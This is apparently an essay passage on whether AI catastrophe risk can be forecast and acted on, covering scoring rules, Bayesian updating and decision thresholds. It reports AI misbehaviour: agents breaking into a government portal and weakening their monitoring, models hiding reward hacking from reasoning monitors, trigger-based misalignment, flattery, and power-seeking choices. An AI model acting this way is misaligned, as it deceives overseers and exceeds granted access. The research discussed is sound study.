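Perhaps we could trust whoever has the best record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a forecaster can greatly exaggerate small risks and still have an excellent record. The reason lies in how people score forecasts. If someone gives an event a probability p, the two most common rules give these penalties:

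- **Brier rule:** (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't.
- **Logarithmic rule:** −ln(p) if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't.

Suppose an event has a one-in-a-million chance of happening and a forecaster says 1%. If it doesn't happen, the penalty is 0.0001 under the Brier rule and about 0.01 under the logarithmic rule. A 50% forecast on an ordinary question adds a penalty of 0.25 or 0.69 under the same rules, so the exaggeration barely changes the forecaster's total score.

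Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict different sets of events. The true probabilities in each set are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below a floor, ε, of 1%. They then estimate how many forecasts it would take to be 95% sure that F gets the better score:

1. G is wrong only about events with a true probability below ε, which make up a share ε of the total.
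2. On those events, G's average extra penalty is roughly of size ε under the logarithmic rule and ε² under the Brier rule.
3. Over all events, F's average advantage is therefore roughly ε² or ε³, which is 0.0001 or 0.000001.
4. Chance also affects the scores. With N forecasts, it moves a forecaster's average score by about √(0.1/N).
5. For F's advantage to stand out, this chance variation must be smaller than the advantage, so N must be around 1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic rule or 1/ε⁶ under the Brier rule.

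With ε = 0.01, that is about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule and a trillion under the Brier rule, more than any human forecaster could make.

However, these numbers are so large mainly because F and G predict different events, so most of the difference in their scores comes from who happened to get the easier questions. If both predicted the same events, their scores would differ only on events whose true probability is below 1%, and roughly 10/ε², or 100,000, forecasts would be enough under either rule. Only about 1,000 of those forecasts would be about events that rare, so an organiser who could identify these events in advance would need only those 1,000.

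It is even easier to catch a forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million. By the rule of three, if the forecaster gives 300 independent events a 1% chance each and none of them happens, 1% is probably too high. So people can detect exaggerated tail risks by testing forecasters on several hundred rare events.

For AI extinction, the harder problem is finding events similar enough to test forecasters' skill fairly. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a forecaster with a superb record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe the prediction, because skill at predicting elections doesn't carry over to predicting alien landings. Similarly, a forecaster who had correctly given tiny probabilities to hundreds of bank failures and volcanic eruptions would have shown good judgement about rare events in general,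 but might still know nothing useful about superintelligence.

They also suspect that the logarithmic rule encourages high estimates, because someone who says 0% gets an infinite penalty if the event happens. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be one in a million or 2%. The best answer under either rule is the average, about 1%, which is close to the top of the range. This is hardly a fault in the rule, because 1% is also the right probability to use when deciding what to do.

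### Unreliable in both directions

Molly Hickman, who worked on the tournament and later for Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that people can't avoid forecasting by refusing to use numbers. Calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, but a vaguer one that is harder to check.

Hickman imagines one person who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. Both then see an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The first person had given such an attack a 1% chance and raises their estimate to one in 1,000. The second had expected it and moves only to 10.2%. The size of each change shows what that person believed about the world.

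The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack, multiplied by a one-in-1,000 risk after it, already gives a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. But this supports Hickman's point, because nobody could have found the mistake if the person had only said the risk was "very small".

Hickman also points to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which began on 24 February 2022. Metaculus users put the chance of an invasion at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% by late January and 70% by 11 February, when some commentators were still writing that Russia would not invade. This is a good example of forecasters combining confusing evidence, but they had reports of troops at the border and got their answer within weeks. People forecasting human extinction from AI have neither advantage.

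Hickman's better argument is that governments can learn from such exercises without relying on the final number. Forecasters have to say which events would alarm or reassure them, and a government can watch for those events. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a similar view. They think forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects can be useful, and Narayanan co-wrote the panel's first report.

A reader of their essay raised a different objection. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk, but the reader asks how they know what would increase the risk if nobody can estimate it reliably. They recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asks why the policies should not also have to work if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate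 the risk, because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify their estimates. This view about the burden of proof doesn't make a low estimate any more reliable than a high one.

Another reader pointed out that it is unclear what precautions the forecasters assumed. An astronomer can calculate the chance that an asteroid will hit if nobody tries to stop it. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product. Some of the panel's forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before AI could kill 10% of humanity. If all the forecasters reason this way, a government that sees a 2% estimate and decides no laws are needed removes one of the reasons the estimate was so low.

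### Forecasts made by AI

In September 2026 the institute launched a dashboard on which several leading AI models estimate the chance of various catastrophes. Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. No one yet knows how far this skill extends to unusual questions.

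Like human experts, AI forecasters have no past cases of human extinction to learn from. They are trained largely on human writing, which includes the tournament's estimates, so any agreement with the experts may come from having those estimates in their training data.

AI systems could at least make it practical to test how well forecasters estimate the chances of rare events. A person who answered ten questions a day would take 27 years to answer 100,000, but an AI system could do it quickly. Researchers would still have to find enough unlikely events that will either happen or fail to happen within a few months. They could then check whether events to which a system assigns a one-in-a-thousand chance happen about that often. No record of human forecasts about AI risk is long enough for that check.

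## What failures of present AI systems show about unforeseen ones

Nobody can check forecasts of AI catastrophe against past AI catastrophes, but people can study the smaller failures of present AI systems. How much one of these failures should change someone's mind depends on how likely it was if the danger is real, compared with how likely it was if the danger is not real.

### How much one incident should change a credence

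This calculation is easiest with odds. Someone with a 5% credence that a class of agents is dangerous has odds of 1 to 19. After an incident,

new odds = old odds × P(incident given danger) / P(incident given no danger).

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an incident if AI agents are dangerous, divided by its probability if they are safe. A 5% credence that they are dangerous corresponds to odds of 1 to 19. If the incident was twice as likely with dangerous agents as with safe ones, the odds become 2 to 19 and the credence rises to about 9.5%. If it was equally likely either way, the credence stays at 5%, however shocking the incident was. Anyone who would raise their credence after an incident should also lower it after a year without one.

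Ten independent incidents, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would raise the 5% to 98%. But if all ten were the same mistake made by one model, they would be little more evidence than a single incident. The ratio also depends on the claim. An agent deleting a company's database is excellent evidence that agents make destructive mistakes, but much weaker evidence that such a mistake will kill a million people.

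### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported an effect they had found by accident and called emergent misalignment. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked it unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of its answers praised Nazis, said AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice to a user who was bored.

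The model gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and about 6% of the time on a broader set. The original model almost never did. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. So the effect depended on whether the assistant in the examples seemed to be deceiving someone, and not on the code alone.

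In another version, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write flawed code only when the request contained a particular marker. The model then gave misaligned answers to about half of the questions with the marker and fewer than one in 1,000 without it. A tester who didn't know about the marker would probably have thought the model was fine.

Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. Asking beforehand gives better evidence than asking afterwards, when many people would say they had expected the results. But the survey can't show how often AI researchers are surprised, because they rarely write papers about experiments that went as everyone expected.

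Later research has partly explained the effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traces it to a pattern of internal activity, something like a bad character, that was already in the model before the extra training. Blocking this pattern during training cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model with no extra training produced rates of up to 45.4%. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before the narrow training to partly predict its answers afterward.

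Zhang and colleagues knew what to look for because someone had already found the effect by accident. So although a sceptic can take their result as a sign that surprises become predictable once people study them, a developer who is about to cause a different effect has no earlier discovery to guide them.

The explanations are also unsettled. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) casts doubt on whether explanations based on internal patterns will hold beyond the particular training data researchers used. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as still contested and cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially when different judges score the same answers. Some of what researchers count as misalignment may just be a model getting worse at everything.

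These experiments are strong evidence that training can change a model's behaviour far more broadly than its developers intend, but much weaker evidence of catastrophe. A model that praises Nazis in a fifth of its answers is easy to catch, although the version with the marker would be harder to catch.

### A break-in that nobody requested

*Fortune* reports that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. In the best-known case, an agent broke into the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Portal in June. The agent was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that it reached both public and non-public files.

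A person who gives an agent a research question would be unlikely to list "it hacks a government" among the risks. The general type of failure was easier to foresee, because a system trained to complete tasks may break a rule that prevents it from completing one.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable". The government did not learn of the breach until September. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) describes officials' anger at the delay, and emails and texts in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show delays inside the government too. The government's response came too late to limit the harm in June, which was probably small because the agent was looking for information for its task and the portal publishes statistics rather than running hospitals or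 paying patients' claims. An agent that broke into a hospital's control systems for an equally innocent reason could do far more damage.

Like the cases in *The Agent Incident Registry*, these 19 can't be used to calculate a failure rate, and OpenAI chose which ones to publish. OpenAI later described two more cases in which agents had weakened the monitoring meant to keep them safe. All of this makes it more credible that agents will do harmful things nobody asked for. But the Medicare agent seems to have been pursuing the task it was given, so its behaviour is little evidence that agents have hostile goals of their own.

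### A penalty in the wrong place

Developers often train a model by scoring its work. Sometimes the model learns to get a high score without doing the task properly, for example by making a program pass its tests without fixing the fault. Google penalised shortcuts like this. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied the penalty to the reasoning the model writes out before it answers, too.

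Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while mentions of shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%, so an engineer who looked only at the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. The share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. On a set of tasks where the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, it would take about 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned.

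Google took these figures from a small run that was not part of any production model, so they don't show whether the mistake affected a model that people use. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the misplaced penalty caused the fall.

This failure was also foreseeable in kind but not in detail. Google's engineers did not foresee the mistake, but they could have foreseen its effect, because Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had reported in March 2025 that penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning can teach it to stop mentioning misbehaviour while continuing it.

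Another training mistake reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively and endorse some of their bad decisions. Automated tests and trials with users had looked good, though some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, after many users complained. Users could notice the flattery because it appeared in ordinary conversation. They would have no such warning of a fault that appears only during a power failure.

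### The outages of November 2026

People can learn from an AI failure only if they know that AI caused it. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. Some people suspected AI. But the Associated Press reported that the government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage.

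Someone with a 5% credence in AI catastrophe who treated the five outages as independent AI failures, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would have ended the week at 63%. Their credence should have changed by close to zero, because large computer systems fail even when AI isn't involved, and people now suspect AI when they do. Those suspicions were therefore about as likely whether or not AI is dangerous.

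People can also miss AI's part in a failure. Companies may not want to admit that their AI system caused a failure, and the Australian government took three months to learn about the Medicare breach. Incident-reporting laws could reduce both kinds of error.

AI did play an indirect part in one of the outages. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch security flaws that AI had found. Few lists of AI dangers would have included people breaking their own systems while fixing them. The outage is evidence that AI can disrupt important systems in unexpected ways, but not that an autonomous AI system will make a disastrous decision.

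### Estimating rare behaviour from limited tests

Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries and then release it to people who send billions. By the 3/n rule, even if a test of that size finds no failures, there could still be a very large number after release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to get more information from the same number of queries.

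Researchers measured the probability that a query would produce bad behaviour, rather than recording only whether it did. A model that refuses a dangerous request 999 times may comply on the thousandth try. Researchers can calculate the probability of a specific answer directly from the model, even if it is far too small to find by asking repeatedly.

The method then works as follows:

1. Measure the probability p of the bad behaviour for each test query.
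2. Take the ten queries with the highest probabilities.
3. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the tiny probabilities.
4. Plot the scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. For the riskiest queries, the points should fall close to a straight line.
5. Extend the line to estimate the riskiest query in a much larger set.

The straight line means that each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the exponent of p, written as a power of ten, shrinks by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries produces the behaviour with probability 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest of 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻² for 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ for 100,000. A behaviour that almost never appears in the test would then appear one time in ten for the riskiest query after release. These numbers are invented, and real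 increases may be much slower.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse, such as requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals, were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the numbers of queries they tried in their main misuse experiment, 72% were. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

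They also forecast how often a model would choose to gain power or avoid being switched off. They asked it multiple-choice questions under different background instructions, such as to act as a health assistant. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. On questions where no instruction in the test had made the bad choice the more likely one, the errors were 14 and 18 points, so the advantage was smaller where forecasts are most useful. A model may also act differently with real powers than it does when answering multiple-choice questions.

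A newer paper, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), estimates the chance that at least one of n future queries will be riskier than some limit. If a share s of the test queries exceed the limit, that chance is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

If s is 0.1%, it is about 86% for 2,000 future queries. The estimates were reliable when the researchers split 7,725 queries into a test set and a larger set representing real use. But all 7,725 came from rephrasing 309 queries 25 times each, so the two sets were bound to be similar.

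Both papers assume that queries after release will resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers will adapt and that people will use models in new settings. Their largest simulated deployments were also far smaller than real ones.

Unforeseen catastrophes pose a more basic difficulty, because someone has to name a behaviour before anyone can measure its probability. A hospital group could use these methods to estimate how often an agent will delete a login that is still needed, but only if someone had thought of that mistake. The methods are good for finding rare examples of known problems, but they would not have revealed emergent misalignment to someone checking only for flawed code.

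### Random errors and consistent wrong goals

Present failures might also show which kind of catastrophe to expect. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results differ from one another. Suppose an agent should remove 10 old logins. If it always removes 14, the bias is 4, the variance is zero and the mean squared error is 16. If it removes 6 half the time and 14 the other half, the bias is zero and the variance is 16, so the mean squared error is the same. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is zero for the consistent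 agent and 100% for the erratic one.

On science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, the models' errors became more incoherent the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but about as incoherent or more so on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

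This is some evidence for the hospital kind of catastrophe over the rogue superintelligence. But incoherence is the share of the error that is random. If a new model's total error falls from 100 to 10 while the random share rises from 50% to 80%, the random error falls from 50 to 8. The new model is more incoherent but much less likely to cause an accident on any given task.

The tests also had clear right answers, so the models had little chance to learn a wrong goal from a badly designed score. Hägele and colleagues warn that where developers do reward the wrong thing, consistent errors could dominate as models improve. The Medicare breach is closer to that case, since breaking in helped the agent with its task. The models in the tests, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, date from 2025 and are much weaker than today's best. Repeating the experiment with current agents on tasks that take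 days would be useful.

Random errors are also less likely to happen in many places at once. Suppose 300 hospitals each run their own copy of an agent, and each copy has a 1% chance of a dangerous error on a given day. If the errors are unrelated, about three hospitals will have one, and the chance that 20 or more do is below one in a billion. If every copy makes the same error in the same circumstances, there is a 1% chance that all 300 fail together. But if a single agent has administrator rights over all the hospitals, one random error could be enough to harm them all.

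Asking an AI system the same question several times and combining the answers reduces random errors. Hägele and colleagues found that the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers they averaged. An agent can't average actions such as deleting a backup, but it could propose the action several times and stop if the proposals disagree. This would catch many erratic mistakes but not consistent ones.

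### From a known mechanism to extinction

Sceptics have good reasons not to infer a catastrophe from these results. Many of the most alarming ones come from contrived tests. Betley and colleagues deliberately trained a model on thousands of deceptive examples, which a company selling a coding assistant would try to avoid. Researchers also look for alarming behaviour and publish it when they find it. If a harmless model has a 1% chance of producing an alarming result in any one test, 300 independent tests have a 95% chance of producing at least one. A published alarming result would then be almost as likely if the model were harmless as if it were dangerous, which means a likelihood ratio close to 1.

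Ordinary training can produce related problems, which weakens the objection that such failures are contrived. Researchers at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in other ways. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a replication with openly available models. These models also learned to cheat and behaved very badly on some tests, but their rates of misbehavior were not consistently high across all tests.

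Sceptics also point out that the harms so far have been small. How reassuring this is depends on why they were small. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of ChatGPT within days, and the same remedy would work for other faults that users notice quickly. The Medicare breach is less reassuring, because the agent's particular goal seems to have limited the harm. Taking comfort from that limited harm would be similar to the error NASA officials made when they were reassured that O-rings had eroded only partway through.

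The sceptics' best argument is that these incidents fall far short of extinction. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) think AI could cause an existential catastrophe without any hostile intention, but insist that each step towards one needs its own evidence. A failure must have serious effects in the world, those effects must spread widely, and attempts to stop them must fail. Extinction also requires that no one survives anywhere, although people live in very different places and can adapt. An AI system breaking into a portal is evidence only of the beginning of this sequence.

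As a made-up example, suppose a mass-death accident requires that agents make a certain kind of mistake (50%), that the mistake spreads to many hospitals (10%), and that nobody stops it in time (20%). The risk is then 1%. If an incident proves that agents make the mistake, the risk rises to 2%, and further demonstrations of the mistake can't raise it any higher. But if someone then discovered that such mistakes almost always spread, the risk would rise to nearly 20%. At that level, if such an accident had a one-in-1,000 chance of leading to extinction, the extinction risk would still be only about 0.02%.

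Most of the recent evidence concerns the step that was already the most plausible, that AI systems can misbehave in ways their makers did not expect. It should persuade people who doubted this, but it should barely move a sceptic who already accepted it and doubts that the damage would spread. That sceptic would learn more from a deliberate test in which several hospitals disconnect a shared agent than from many more examples of strange chatbot answers.

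Present failures are better evidence for an accident that kills 100,000 people than for extinction, because predicting such an accident doesn't require explaining why the survivors could not recover. They provide little evidence either way about another route to catastrophe that Sienicki and Sienicki describe, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI systems that they permanently lose control of their future. That could happen without any dramatic failure. It could even happen more easily if the systems worked well, because people would have less reason to take the decisions back.

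## How the cost of being wrong sets the standard of evidence

Someone who has weighed the forecasts and the failures of present AI systems may still be unsure whether a catastrophe is coming. How much more evidence they should want before acting depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The philosopher Heather Douglas, whom Price quotes, contrasts hospitals with courts. Emergency departments test many people for heart attacks who turn out to be fine, because missing a heart attack is much worse than running a needless test. Criminal courts let some guilty people go free so that they convict fewer innocent ones.

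### Inductive risk

The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't avoid value judgements. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be should depend on how bad a mistake would be. We want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

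Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had asked themselves that question. Years later, Compton reportedly mentioned a limit of three in a million on the chance of this, which is the kind of answer Rudner was looking for.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide whether to accept it. Suppose tests make it probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. A doctor wants to give it to children and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The probability may be high enough for the monkeys but too low for the children, so a scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe will mislead one of them. If the scientist reports the probability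 instead, the doctor and the vet can each decide whether it is high enough.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 95% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 95%, and so has judged the evidence for it good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he admitted that his view had serious difficulties. For example, it needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities, and it doesn't resemble ordinary science, in which textbooks state laws without saying how probable they are.

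Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* gives a more practical answer to Jeffrey. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats given dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists have since re-examined the same slides of the rats' livers twice and counted different numbers of tumours each time. In the 1990 review, which the paper industry had requested, seven pathologists settled their disagreements by majority vote. Counting doubtful growths as harmless may leave the public with too little protection, while counting them as cancer may burden industry with needless rules. A regulator who sees only the final result can't correct for how the pathologists classified the doubtful growths.

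People who score AI tests have to make similar choices. Suppose an agent does something clearly dangerous in 3 of 10,000 tests and something doubtful in another 40. Its failure rate is 0.03% if the doubtful cases don't count and 0.43% if they do. The tester can report both figures, which is a good answer to Douglas when only a few such choices arise. With dozens, the range may become too wide to be useful. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) argue in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* that no formal method can remove the trade-off between saying more and avoiding error. Steele also thinks, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, that scientists who advise governments can't avoid value judgements, for practical reasons.

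Jeffrey's division of labour still seems a good aim, even if nobody can follow it perfectly, because it separates the reasons for acting on a risk from the evidence for it, which people easily confuse. The prospect of eight billion deaths is a reason to act on a smaller probability, but it doesn't make those deaths any more probable. Douglas agrees that wanting something to be true is never evidence for it, and the same goes for fearing it.

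### The action threshold

Someone who has estimated a probability still has to decide whether it is high enough to act on. Many actions are all or nothing, even though belief comes in degrees. Jeffrey's example is a skater on a frozen lake, who can be 80% sure that the ice will hold but can't choose to fall only partway in if it breaks.

Suppose a catastrophe has probability p and would cause a loss L. A precaution costs C and removes a fraction r of the risk. Without the precaution, the expected loss is pL. With it, the expected total is C + (1 − r)pL. The precaution is worth taking if this total is less than pL, which is true when prL is greater than C. The probability must therefore be above

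p* = C / (rL).

To apply this action threshold to human extinction, we need a value for L. Valuing eight billion lives at $1 million each gives $8 quadrillion. If a precaution would halve the risk, then r = 0.5 and rL is $4 quadrillion. A $10 billion programme of testing and monitoring is then worth its cost if the probability of extinction is above 2.5 in a million. A $10 trillion measure, such as a long halt to AI development, is worth its cost only if the probability is above 0.25%.

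Someone with a credence of 0.1% should therefore support the first measure and oppose the second. The amount of evidence needed depends on the precaution it is meant to justify.

The value of $1 million per life is low by the standards of rich countries. Johnson used $5 million in his analysis of the collider case, which would make each threshold a fifth as high. He also criticised the judge Richard Posner for valuing lives less when the probability of losing them is tiny. Johnson objected that a life is worth the same however likely it is to end. Discounting lives in that way would also count the low probability twice, in both p and L.

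The threshold is higher for smaller catastrophes. At $1 million per life, an accident that killed 100,000 people would be a loss of $100 billion. Suppose that requiring a person to approve every deletion of a hospital login would cost $20 million a year and prevent 80% of such accidents. The rule is worth having if the annual risk is above 0.025%, or one in 4,000. That is a hundred times the threshold for the $10 billion programme, although the rule costs far less.

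The fraction r is often the hardest number to estimate. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) considered a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. He assumed that spending could remove at most half of this risk, and that spending one full year's national income would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy was to spend 15.8% of national income every year for the decade, even if people cared nothing about future generations.

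Under the same assumptions, his approximate formula puts the best level of spending at zero once the risk falls below about a third of 1%. But nobody has measured how much such spending would reduce the risk, so the 15.8% could be far too high or too low. Someone who believes the danger is real but thinks safety research achieves almost nothing can oppose paying for it without contradiction.

### When the precaution has risks of its own

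Precautions can also cause harm. If a precaution adds a probability q of some other loss M, the threshold becomes

p* = (C + qM) / (rL).

Suppose the $10 billion programme has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing an extinction that would not otherwise have happened, perhaps because the testers build a dangerous system to study it. The probability of extinction needed to justify the programme then rises from 2.5 to 22.5 in a million. A precaution that adds as much risk as it removes is not worth taking, however likely the catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI development are like this, so they could oppose them even if they accepted a high estimate of the risk.

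Halting AI would mean giving up its benefits. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) assumes that advanced AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year, but still concludes that a planner acting for everyone should allow its development only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. An extra dollar matters less to people who are already rich, so even very fast growth does little to make up for a risk of death.

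Jones reports that in his earlier model, fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality. Similarly, a patient with an incurable disease might reasonably accept a risk that a healthy person would reject.

These calculations also add up everyone's gains and losses as if they belonged to one person. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a precaution can harm some people much more than others. A ban on releasing AI models openly would mostly hurt the people and companies who would have used them. Those people and companies can fairly ask for a better justification than a favourable total, especially when the total depends on a guessed probability.

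### Big bang, low bar

The more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. Price thinks public debate about AI often neglects this reasoning about when to act. His slogan for it is "big bang, low bar", which he hopes will become as familiar as "correlation is not causation".

Price was responding to an editorial in the journal *Nature* that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering and urged people to discuss present harms instead. He argues that the editors could not have had enough expertise to rule out a danger that some leading AI scientists took seriously. To dismiss it responsibly, he says, they would have had to be extremely confident and to have considered how likely they were to be wrong.

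One objection Price answers is that engineers can base their probabilities on evidence, whereas nobody can do so for AI. He replies that this is a difference of degree, because people who manage risks often have to rely on rough and disputed expert judgements. He adds that they can't avoid the problem by doing nothing, since that is also a choice. His reply is persuasive, but it doesn't make the rough numbers accurate, and a threshold of 0.25% is of little use to someone who can't tell whether the risk is 0.01% or 5%.

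The other objection is that Price's principle would forbid almost anything if someone claimed that a big enough disaster was possible. Price accepts that this is a reasonable worry in general, and says we have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. For AI, he says, the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. The forecasts support him, since even the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave extinction a 0.38% chance, which is above the thresholds for both the $10 billion and $10 trillion measures.

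Price's suggestion for an acceptable level of risk is less convincing. He takes commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit for AI that could threaten the species. People can count flights, but it isn't clear what would correspond to one flight in AI development. Nobody could show that any policy, even stopping development, met such a limit.

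The principle also applies to missing something good. In *Gatekeeping*, Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026) use it to criticise how scientists treated cold fusion, the 1989 claim that two chemists had produced nuclear fusion on a tabletop. Most attempts to repeat the experiment failed, and within months most scientists regarded the subject as disreputable. Messinger and colleagues, some of whom work in the field, argue that scientists should have required more evidence before dismissing cold fusion, because wrongly rejecting a source of cheap, clean energy would have been a very serious mistake.

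Cold fusion would be so valuable that even a small chance of success is a reasonable argument for funding more experiments, but not for closing power stations in the expectation that cold fusion will replace them. Similarly, weak evidence of a possible AI catastrophe can be enough to justify studying it, but expensive precautions need stronger evidence. The possible benefits of AI are also large enough to take seriously on weak evidence.

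### Pascal's mugging and probability cut-offs

The worry about inflated disasters is a form of Pascal's mugging. In Nick Bostrom's version, a mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with many times what it is worth. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying. The mugger raises the promised reward until its expected value is more than the wallet's value, even with the tiny probability Pascal gives to being repaid. Someone who always maximises expected value seems to have to hand over the wallet.

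Pascal could reply that bigger promises are less believable. If promising ten times as much makes the mugger a tenth as credible, he gains nothing by raising the reward. This is plausible for a stranger who can name any number he likes, though it's hard to say why credibility should fall at exactly that rate.

If the worst possible outcome is the death of everyone now alive, L has a fixed maximum, and an alarmist can't use this trick to lower the action threshold by inventing something worse. But some people also count everyone who would never be born. If there could be a million future people for each person alive today, and all of them count equally, the threshold for the $10 trillion measure falls from 0.25% to 2.5 in a billion. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance that God exists outweighs everything else because the reward is infinite.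 They are right that it would make almost any precaution look worthwhile. But believers in AI risk don't need this reasoning if their probabilities exceed the thresholds for people alive today.

A more drastic solution is to treat every probability below some cut-off as zero, which would justify refusing the mugger however much he promises. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon suggested a cut-off of one in 10,000. That was roughly the chance that a healthy 56-year-old man would die within the next day, a risk such men do not worry about.

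The main difficulty with ignoring risks below a cut-off is deciding whether to apply the cut-off to each action or to many actions together. Suppose a ten-mile drive has a one-in-10-million chance of killing you. Someone who ignores any risk below one in a million would never fasten a seat belt, although 50,000 such drives add up to a risk of about 0.5%. Similarly, a 1% risk of catastrophe spread evenly over a million uses of AI agents is only about one in 100 million per use, so a company that applied the cut-off to each use could ignore the risk every time.

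Defenders of a cut-off can reply that it should apply to the total risk of a policy. That handles the seat belt case, but people still have to decide which risks belong to one policy. The total could be above or below the cut-off depending on whether they count one hospital, one company or the whole industry.

Any particular cut-off is also arbitrary. If it is one in a million, a danger of 1.1 in a million counts in full while a danger of 0.9 in a million is ignored. Nobody can estimate the risk from AI that precisely. In the 2022 tournament, rewording the question moved the public's median estimate of extinction risk from far above one in a million to far below it.

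### Versions of the precautionary principle

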